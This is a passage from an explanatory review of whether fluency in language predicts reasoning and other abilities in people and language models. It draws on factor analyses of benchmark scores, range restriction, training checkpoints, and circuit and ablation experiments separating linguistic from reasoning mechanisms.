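Rothschild partly acknowledges an important limitation of this comparison. A model that learns English from billions of pages also learns their content, including explanations, arguments and solved problems, which most videos lack. Language models might therefore succeed more because they have access to recorded human reasoning than because words are compact. Rothschild also warns against drawing firm conclusions about people, who learn from far less text and have many abilities that do not come from language.

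### From adult brains to language models

Scans of adult brains, like the cases of aphasia, cannot show what a machine will learn from text. A child can learn about objects by handling them and about other people by watching them, but a model trained only on text has to get its grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of objects from that same text. Lupyan and colleagues give the example of a model that can both make verbs agree with their subjects and diagnose patients. It may use different internal mechanisms for the two tasks, but that would not show that its ability to diagnose is independent of language. Nor would finding separate or shared mechanisms settle whether a model can reason.

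The scans do show that the link between talk and thought depends on how a particular speaker is built. Casto and colleagues report that the language network responds as strongly to the nonsensical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They infer that the network captures how people talk about things but does not check what they say against the world. A healthy adult usually talks sense because other networks help to supply and check the content. Well-formed sentences do not guarantee that a speaker has those other abilities. Casto and colleagues compare the language network to early models such as GPT-2, which had mastered many patterns of language but struggled to use it for practical purposes.

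This contingency is compatible with the view that language builds thought. Lupyan and colleagues expect a rich model of the world only from a sufficiently powerful learner with enough text, and a system can become fluent well before it reaches that point. Rothschild imagines a program that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, gives the useless answer, in perfect English, that birds build nests in many states. He credits language models with reasoning because their answers are relevant and often correct, not because their sentences are well formed.

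## How far language scores predict other abilities across people and models

Language and reasoning can use separate mechanisms and still be correlated. A stroke can destroy a man's grammar and leave his arithmetic intact, even if people who are better with language also tend to be better at arithmetic. A correlation measures that tendency across a population, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no tendency either way. Similarly, a person can lose an arm and keep both legs, yet people with long arms usually have long legs. For judging an unfamiliar speaker or AI system, the correlation is more useful than evidence of separate mechanisms, because it determines how well a language score predicts abilities that nobody has tested.

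Two separate abilities can become correlated because a common cause, such as good schooling, improves both. One ability may help the other develop, as Lupyan and colleagues believe language does for reasoning. Tests of different abilities also overlap, since a child has to understand the wording of an arithmetic question before answering it.

### Vocabulary and the general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

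Factor analysis is a way to summarise this pattern. It starts with the correlation between every pair of tests and looks for a small number of unmeasured dimensions, called factors, that would reproduce those correlations. A factor that affects every test is a general factor. With scores in standard deviations from the average, the simplest version is

score = λ × g + everything else.

Here g is a person's position on the general factor, and λ is the test's loading, which measures how closely scores on the test track that factor. The squared loading is the share of the variation in the test's scores that the general factor accounts for. Multiplying the loadings of two tests gives the correlation that the general factor alone would produce between them.

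*Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* gives loadings for the 15 parts of a standard intelligence test for children. Vocabulary, in which children explain what words mean, had the second-highest loading, 0.70. The table compares Vocabulary with some of the other parts.

| Part of the test | What the child does | Loading on the general factor | Correlation with Vocabulary due to the general factor |
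|---|---|---|---|
| Letter–Number Sequencing | Recalls a mixed list of letters and numbers in order | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Arithmetic | Solves sums mentally | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Matrix Reasoning | Completes a visual pattern | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Block Design | Copies a pattern with blocks | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Coding | Copies symbols against the clock | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Cancellation | Marks target pictures against the clock | 0.28 | 0.19 |

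Vocabulary had a loading of 0.71 in a German sample of 823, according to *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability*. Block Design, which requires no speech, had almost the same loading, 0.69.

A correlation of 0.46 is useful but leaves a lot of uncertainty. A child who knows more words than 84 percent of other children would, on average, outscore about 68 percent of them on visual patterns. Vocabulary would account for only about a fifth of the variation in pattern scores. A vocabulary test is also more informative than fluent conversation, because it covers the meanings of progressively rarer words, which many fluent children do not know.

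A general factor summarizes correlations, and researchers disagree about what causes it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, lists several theories that don't assume a single underlying ability. In one, each test draws on many small processes, and any two tests share some of them. In another, abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* likewise contrasts the idea that test scores have common sources with the idea of a network of related abilities.

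The correlation between language scores and other abilities in people might not carry over to machines, whatever its cause. A child hears a limited number of words and must work out many meanings from a few examples, which takes some reasoning, whereas a language model encounters most words thousands of times.

### Early studies of language models

Researchers apply factor analysis to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82 percent of the variation. They interpreted these as comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning, such as solving mathematical problems; and core language modelling, which combined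 text prediction with BLiMP, a test of whether a model finds grammatical sentences more probable than ungrammatical ones.

This study is especially relevant to fluency because it measured command of linguistic form separately. Language modelling correlated at 0.43 with comprehension but only 0.22 with reasoning (95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.53). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. Grammar test scores correlated at just 0.15 with scores on school mathematics problems and 0.27 with scores on competition problems, while the two mathematics tests correlated at 0.96 with each other.

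The study has serious limitations. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.1, so those two models largely determine any correlation with reasoning. Text prediction is also an imperfect measure of fluency. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated positively with reasoning scores (0.44) and negatively with language-modelling scores (−0.50). A tuned model may write good English but be worse at predicting how a tweet continues.

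Ilić and Gignac found a much stronger general pattern in a larger sample. They started with 3,862 models and had 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. None of the tests separately measured grammar or text prediction, which may be one reason Ilić and Gignac did not find a separate language factor like Burnell's.

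Test length explains part of the difference between people and models. Ilić and Gignac point out that a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less of the random error that lowers correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the usual human figure.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 base models, which had not had instruction tuning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation and the first three for about 97 percent. Using these components and the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform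 as an agent, on tasks that require a series of actions.

### The general factor in 2026

Recent studies also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on that factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Its 12 benchmarks included academic questions, scientific programming and tests designed to resemble paid work. All were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

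| Study | Models with complete scores | Tests | Variation accounted for by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different tests and two different methods. Principal components also include variation specific to a single test, which factor analysis is designed to exclude.

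Even when one factor dominates, others can matter. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On benchmarks that resembled paid work, predictions from several factors explained about 4 percentage points more of the variation in scores than predictions from a single general score. This was true of linear methods, which predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees the single score did better. A buyer who knows only a model's overall score could therefore predict its other scores fairly well, and might do slightly better with a fuller profile.

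These findings concern general performance, of which fluency is only a small part. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests grammar or prose. A closer substitute for a fluency score might be a model's ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between estimated capability and LMArena ranking across 69 models. Voters presumably reward correct and useful answers as well as good writing, so the figure does not isolate the effect of fluency. The paper also warns that almost any competent measure of capability would correlate with LMArena rankings.

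### Tests that use words

Most benchmarks in these studies present questions in words and require answers in words or code. A model that misreads instructions will lose marks on all of them, which raises the correlations between them. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, which is partly why they avoided the term "artificial general intelligence". Zhu's main analysis excluded the one benchmark that used images, because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66.

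Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on images as well as text. One of their tests was based on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be above 0.6, but the result is a reason not to assume that the general factor extends to visual problems.

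The models did better with text than with images. On a task of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the image. People did better with images on the matrices, averaging 81 percent on the image version and about 44 percent on the text version. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle images better. Researchers would still need to measure the correlation between verbal and visual ability separately, because the text benchmarks provide no information about it.

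Adding more kinds of verbal tasks does not solve this problem. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation in 83 models' scores across six domains of creativity. Tests on very different subjects can still produce one strong factor if they depend on many of the same skills.

### Size, release date and shared training

The correlations may also arise because some models are larger or newer than others. A larger model trained on more text is usually better at grammar, history and arithmetic, even if it uses different internal mechanisms for each. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

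In Burnell and colleagues' data, model size correlated at 0.49 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Holding size constant with the standard formula reduces the correlation between language modelling and reasoning from 0.22 to −0.04. Among models of the same size, then, better language modelling would not predict better reasoning, though the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning remains positive after the same adjustment, falling from 0.51 to about 0.25.

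Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly adjusted for model size across 19 reasoning and language tasks, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. But stretching differences near the top and bottom of the scale also broke up the dominant factor, even when the analysis did not include size. The apparent number of abilities therefore depends partly on how researchers scale the scores.

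Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and linked about 40 percent of the variation in scores to model size. They also point out that many entries are modified versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

Companies often do not publish the size of their newest systems, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the general factor's share of the variation common to the tests from about 75 percent to 60 percent. Release date may reflect progress in training methods, so the adjustment could remove some genuine differences in general ability along with the time trend.

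Writing ability can still help predict reasoning ability when the two are correlated because of model size. If larger models do both better, good writing is a sign of a larger model, which probably reasons better too. The prediction fails when good writing no longer indicates a larger model, for instance because developers trained a small model to imitate the prose of a large one. Adjusting for size cannot show whether the same parts of a network handle both abilities. Researchers investigate that by disabling those parts.

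### When every model is near the ceiling

Even a strong correlation does little to help compare systems whose language skills are almost the same. Suppose language skill correlates at 0.80 with planning ability across a wide range of models, and both are measured in standard deviations. Among models with equal language skill, planning ability would still have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.80²) = 0.60.

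Now suppose that an assessor compares only recent models, whose language skill varies a fifth as much. The calculation has three steps:

1. Differences in language now account for a spread in planning of only 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16.
2. The spread from other sources is still 0.60, so the total is √(0.16² + 0.60²) = 0.62.
3. The correlation among these models is 0.16 ÷ 0.62 = 0.26.

In general, if *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the spread in language skill among the selected models divided by the spread in the full group, the new correlation is

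r′ = ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²).

| Spread in language skill, compared with the full group | Correlation with planning | Variation in planning that language accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.80 | 64% |
| Half | 0.55 | 31% |
| One fifth | 0.26 | 7% |
| One tenth | 0.13 | 2% |

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter around it is equally wide at every level of language skill. The underlying relationship has not changed in this example, and a model with much worse language would still probably plan worse. But an assessor can no longer use language scores to rank the models they are likely to compare. Real scores might predict planning even less well than the formula suggests, because a difference of one question in a hundred between two models may be due to chance.

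Models that reach the top score on a language test may still differ in language skill. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, but a harder test of style or rare grammatical constructions might separate it from its successors. Developers and testers already replace easy benchmarks in other subjects. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that its estimates of overall capability are most precise for the strongest models, because those models take more tests. The information lost when models reach the top score therefore affects language scores more than the measurement of general capability.

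### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor explained more of the variation in scores while companies were mostly building larger models by similar methods, then less as they began to specialise. According to the abstract, its share on four tests fell from 92 percent to 64 percent after models trained to reason step by step appeared in late 2024. But the 64 percent comes from only four models, too few for the statistical test Krakauer uses to decide how many factors are real.

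A better comparison uses five tests and seven models from each of two periods. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer argues that the drop reflects real divergence between models, since each period was too short for general progress to affect the result.

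However, the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. Scores on one mathematics test were rising by about 34 percentage points a year, so newer models had more time to pull ahead of older ones on every test in the earlier period. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the periods, which left less room for models to differ. Both changes could weaken the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised.

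Removing the time trend from all 19 models with complete scores reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, the same as in the later period. No analysis confirmed a second factor, and Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for one is only suggestive. There are signs of specialisation beneath the general factor. For example, school arithmetic and advanced science questions had a strong negative correlation after the first component was removed. Zhu's later and larger sample still had one dominant factor in July 2026, but its figures can't be compared directly with Krakauer's because the tests were different.

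### Whether intelligences fall on one line

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to ranking minds on a single scale at all. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others.
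2. There is no correct way to list them all and decide how much each should count.
3. Different reasonable choices would put the same systems in different orders.
4. Therefore no single scale of general intelligence is more than one arbitrary summary among many.

One view contrasts "familiar" human intelligence with the "strange" intelligence expected of AI, which would combine superhuman ability at some tasks with surprising failures at others that people find easy. If so, an odd mistake would not prove that a system lacks broad ability, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't prove that a person lacks it. A high IQ test score would not prove that a system has broad ability either, because the score may predict other abilities in people without doing so in AI.

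The benchmark studies seem to contradict this view, since one number summarises 12 tests quite well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that the tests cover a narrow selection of what a system might do, and that most use words. They also say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Those correlations can be measured, and they are strong among current language models on written tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect exceptions like the weak result for visual patterns.

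Their objection applies most clearly to systems built in different ways. A chess program and a self-driving car would both score zero on a vocabulary test, so the score would not help predict which one could navigate to city hall.

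## Experiments on training and internal circuits in language models

Besides comparing models' test scores, researchers can experiment on the networks themselves. They can test copies of a model saved at different points in training to see which abilities appear first. They can also disable chosen parts of a trained model, more precisely than anyone could in a human brain, and see which abilities get worse.

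### The order in which abilities appear

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested eight open models from the Pythia family, which had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Pythia's developers released many saved copies of the models, known as checkpoints, and the researchers ran two sets of grammar tests, including BLiMP, at 34 of them. Six other tests measured functional competence through questions about school science, social situations, everyday physics and common sense.

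Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, just over 1 percent of training. Functional competence emerged later and continued to grow. The three smallest models did no better than chance on many functional tests. Untrained networks with random parameters scored above chance on grammar but not on the functional tests, so a grammar score slightly above chance need not reflect any learning.

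Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, studied a model's writing as well as its scores. They followed OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through ten checkpoints between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, the model continued openings such as "Once upon" and "Bob went" for up to 256 tokens. Another model, trained on sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, then rated every generated sentence.

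Ratings of OLMo-2's prose rose sharply between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, and its scores on BLiMP and a similar grammar test rose at around 10 billion. The model was therefore writing well-formed prose after about 0.3 percent of its main training run. Its scores on arithmetic, school mathematics problems, science questions and common sense followed different patterns. Its knowledge and reasoning scores kept improving after its prose had become acceptable. Grammar scores in two Pythia models rose at a similar point. In French and Chinese, which made up little of OLMo-2's training text, grammar developed later and more slowly than in English.

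The model learned one non-linguistic skill before grammar. It could tell correctly nested brackets, such as ([]), from incorrectly nested ones, such as ([)]. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest that it may have learned a general mechanism for continuing patterns, or just learned which pairs of neighbouring brackets never occur in a correct string. Language still came before the kinds of reasoning that most people would want from an assistant.

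Formal competence may itself develop in stages. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books" and "I love book". In the Pythia models, the preference for correct forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion training tokens. The internal representations of words settled only after 100 billion, which the researchers take as a sign that models learn meanings later than forms. They measured how closely a word's representation resembled its final version. This shows when the representation stopped changing, which may not be when the model could first use the word properly.

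The order of acquisition also depends on the tests. Choosing between two forms of a verb is easier than solving a school mathematics problem, and a harder grammar test would presumably level off later. AlKhamissi and colleagues add that tests which count only right answers can make gradual improvement look sudden. Neither point makes fluency a much better measure of progress. Someone who judged OLMo-2 by its grammar would have seen rapid improvement in the first 13 billion tokens and very little over the remaining 99.7 percent of the run, while the model was learning much of its science and mathematics. Garbled prose would still be a sign that a training run had barely started or had gone wrong.

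### Tracing one choice of verb

Training checkpoints show when an ability appears, but two abilities that appear at different times could still depend on mostly the same parts of the network. Mahowald and colleagues proposed that a model that used language as people do might need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence. Developers could design this separation, or it could emerge in training. To look for it, researchers need to find the parts of a network that a task, such as subject-verb agreement, depends on.

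1. The researchers write a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect and need different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is".
2. They run both inputs through the model and record the activation of every neuron. A neuron here is a single unit of the network, and its activation is a number that says how strongly it responds.
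3. They give each neuron a score, using a method called attribution patching:

   score = (activation for "keys" − activation for "key") × effect on the verb.

A neuron's effect is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Researchers run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" again, but give the highest-scoring neurons the activations they had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model now prefers "is", its choice of verb depended on those neurons.

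Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its effect on the verb is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron might have activations of 3.0 and 0.5 but an effect of only 0.01, for a score of 0.025. This second neuron responds more strongly to the plural than the first does but has almost no influence on the verb.

Large models have millions of neurons, so altering them one at a time would take millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the scores from a few runs, and the last step, a form of ablation, checks these estimates. Some researchers set the chosen neurons to zero instead, but a neuron may rarely be at zero in normal use, and the unnatural value can harm the model in ways unrelated to the neuron's function.

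### Small circuits with little in common

A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can still do a task when researchers ablate everything else. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming plurals of invented words, such as "trults" from "trult". Their functional tasks included naming a country's capital and remembering which of several boxes contained an apple.

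They measured how well a circuit does a task by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered input) ÷ (whole model's score − score on the altered input).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model given the wrong sentence. The circuit chosen for each task was the smallest with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, the circuit for agreement contained only 0.71 percent of a model's connections, and the one for answering questions about the colours of objects contained 3 percent.

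The circuits for different formal tasks shared few connections, whereas they should share many if models had a single region for language. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal task paired with a functional one. The human language network, by contrast, responds to both grammar and word meaning.

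A different comparison gave some support for a division between formal and functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran each task through the circuits for the others. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one, depending on which circuit they used. Counting shared connections treats them all as equally important, while this comparison gives more weight to those that affect the answer most. Still, the formal tasks were only weakly unified, since a circuit for one typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

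Closely related grammatical skills may share more circuitry. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) states its finding in its title. Hanna and colleagues used more varied formal tasks, including one, completing "Roses are a type of", that has more to do with word meanings than with agreement.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

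Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer division. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains, which they chose to match separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For example, a model might have to say whether charcoal or a steel knife blade absorbs the light of a torch (physical reasoning), or how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition (social reasoning).

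For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons by attribution score, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one of them. This overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

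| Domain | Tasks | Neurons shared within the domain | Neurons shared with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

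Language was the ability most clearly separate from the others. Ablating its neurons lowered the models' accuracy on other language tasks by about a fifth and barely affected their accuracy on reasoning tasks. Ablating the neurons for reasoning tasks lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points, a result that matters more for anyone who judges a system by its prose. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy losses was not statistically significant on its own.

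Han and colleagues also asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons disabled, the model made grammatical errors but correctly explained that the heated band would pull back more weakly. When the researchers disabled its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but wrongly concluded that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This is a single example, and the researchers disabled 5 percent of neurons instead of 0.1 percent to make the effect visible.

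These results bear on whether the separation in people is an accident of evolution, a question that Kean and colleagues left open. Brains may separate functions partly because using few neurons for each task saves energy. Training does not reward language models for saving energy. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons instead keep one skill from interfering with another. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to follow the grammar, eliminate suspects, infer motives and work out the path of a bullet. If the same neurons did all of this, training that improved the model's predictions about bullets could worsen its predictions about motives. The experiment did not test this explanation. The models also learned from text that people wrote, so they are not wholly independent evidence about how a mind has to be organised.

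### Arithmetic in numerals and in words

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap even if the tasks require different kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the 46 tasks by the text of their questions, using four measures of wording and meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the four domains, the best of these measures scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the grouping based on neurons. Similar wording may therefore explain some of the pattern but not all of it.

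A more direct test is to change the wording while keeping the problem the same. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako and colleagues tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on calculating expressions written either in numerals, such as 2 × 1 + 3, or in words, such as "two times one plus three". In another task, the models only had to spell out the expression in words. The table shows the faithfulness of four circuits in one model, Qwen3-8B, when each circuit contained 2.5 percent of the model's connections.

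| Circuit | Arithmetic in numerals | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out an expression | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit for numerals scored 0.53 on sums written in words, almost as high as the 0.57 scored by the circuit for words, but neither circuit worked for agreement. The model therefore seems to calculate in much the same way whether a sum is written in numerals or words. A value above 1, as for agreement, means that the circuit outperformed the whole model, probably because it left out parts that work against the right answer.

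Other figures in the table show less separation between tasks. The agreement circuit recovered 0.24 of the model's performance on numerals, two-fifths of what the arithmetic circuit recovered. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few influential connections may serve many tasks, so two circuits can overlap little without being independent. Calculating and spelling out also look more alike in this table than in the count of shared connections. Circuits of a fixed size may include connections that the task does not need, and the similarity shrank when the researchers kept only the smallest circuit that worked.

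They also looked for a shared mechanism in tasks where grammar and arithmetic seem most alike. The models had to find the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 × 5 in 6 + 2 × 5, and the central word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sentences had a faithfulness of 0.18 on expressions, and the circuit for expressions had a faithfulness of 0.14 on sentences. People, by contrast, show some priming between sentences and expressions with similar structures. This may be because the models combine many shortcuts instead of working through an expression step by step, as people learn to do at school.

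### How firm the division is

The size of the division depends on how many neurons count as important. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with stricter and looser cut-offs. In the table, the shares of neurons are averages across all six models, while the accuracy losses come from Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Neurons counted as important | Shared, same domain | Shared, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
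|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

At the strictest cut-off, tasks in the same domain shared more than five times as many neurons as tasks in different domains, but only 1.4 times as many at the loosest. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since any two large selections from the same network will overlap, but ablating the top 5 percent of neurons also considerably impaired performance across domains. The models appear to have a specialised core for each domain, along with many neurons that contribute a little to several domains.

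This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found less division. Their circuits of neurons included everything a task needed, so they took up far more than 0.1 percent of the model. They also used smaller models and only about five tasks of each kind.

Attribution patching can also miss neurons that a model uses to read the problem, because it picks out neurons whose activation differs between the two versions. A model has to read "Ali just won the competition" in much the same way as "Ali just lost the competition", so neurons that do the same reading in both will get low scores. Brain researchers face a similar difficulty when they subtract activity during an easy deduction from activity during a hard one. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, when the model has already processed most of the question. Their language neurons are therefore the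 ones that help choose the right word or ending. Disabling them leaves reasoning intact, but that does not mean a model could solve a problem posed in words without understanding the words. The researchers suggest that the early layers interpret the text and pass the result to the neurons that reason about it.

The tasks were short, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Newer systems often write out long reasoning before they answer, and grammatical damage might do more harm if each step depends on the text of the one before. The rubber-band example suggests that some reasoning can survive such damage, but one paragraph is too little evidence to generalise from. The largest model in these experiments had 123 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers cannot apply it to the leading commercial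 systems.

Earlier attempts produced mixed results. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) selected neurons by comparing responses to sentences and nonwords, as brain researchers do, and found that setting these neurons to zero impaired language. According to Han and colleagues, the same approach worked less consistently for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues doubt even the result for language. In any model, a few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a search for large differences tends to find them. Interfering with them can severely impair everything the model does. Han and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by substituting activations from the alternative problem instead of zeros. When they tried zeros in one model as a check, the division between domains remained.

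### Grammar without reasoning in GPT-2

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, about 200 to 1,000 times fewer than their main models. They counted a pair of problems as correct only if the model got both versions right, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Domain | GPT-2 | Average of the six larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 77% | 83% |
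| Formal reasoning | 3% | 85% |
| Physical reasoning | 5% | 81% |
| Social reasoning | 9% | 77% |

GPT-2 scored below chance on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a question, even when Ali had won in one and lost in the other. Its neurons divided only between language tasks and all other tasks. When the researchers left out the language tasks, almost no pattern remained.

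Attribution patching cannot find the neurons behind an ability that a model lacks, so the missing divisions are unsurprising. Han and colleagues included GPT-2 mainly to show that the wording of the tasks does not create the four domains by itself. The accuracy figures are more important for judging fluency. An assessor who tested only grammar would have put GPT-2 six points behind models that outperform it by about 70 to 80 points on reasoning.

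All seven models learned mainly by predicting text, and nobody designed separate parts for reasoning into the six larger ones. Developers also trained those six to follow instructions, but earlier research suggests that such training mostly strengthens existing circuits. Learning from text can therefore produce circuits for reasoning, as Lupyan and colleagues would expect if language carries a model of the world. It can also produce good grammar long before those circuits develop, or without them. We cannot tell from this comparison why GPT-2 lacked them, because it was smaller than the other models, learned from less text and was not trained to follow instructions.

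## What fluent AI systems have and have not been able to do

For several years, most language models, like GPT-2, were much better at grammar than at reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues described this pattern in January 2023 and again in a 2024 revision of their paper. Since then, models have gone from failing at multiplication to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their English was already good in 2023 and had little room to improve, so their record is a useful test of whether fluency predicts other abilities.

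### The verdict of 2023 and 2024

A model did not have to be enormous to learn good grammar. Mahowald and colleagues cite one trained on about as much language as a child might hear. It scored 86 percent on BLiMP, the test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89 percent for people.

The same paper lists many failures of functional competence. GPT-3 could add and subtract two-digit numbers, but it struggled to add three-digit numbers or multiply two-digit ones. GPT-4 still made mistakes with large numbers. Models also lost track of what they had written, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."

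Models also did badly on variations of a standard puzzle about beliefs. In the usual version, one character moves an object while another is away, and the model has to say where the absent character thinks the object is. When testers made small changes, such as having someone tell the absent character about the move, models did worse than chance. They had probably learned the answer that fits the usual version.

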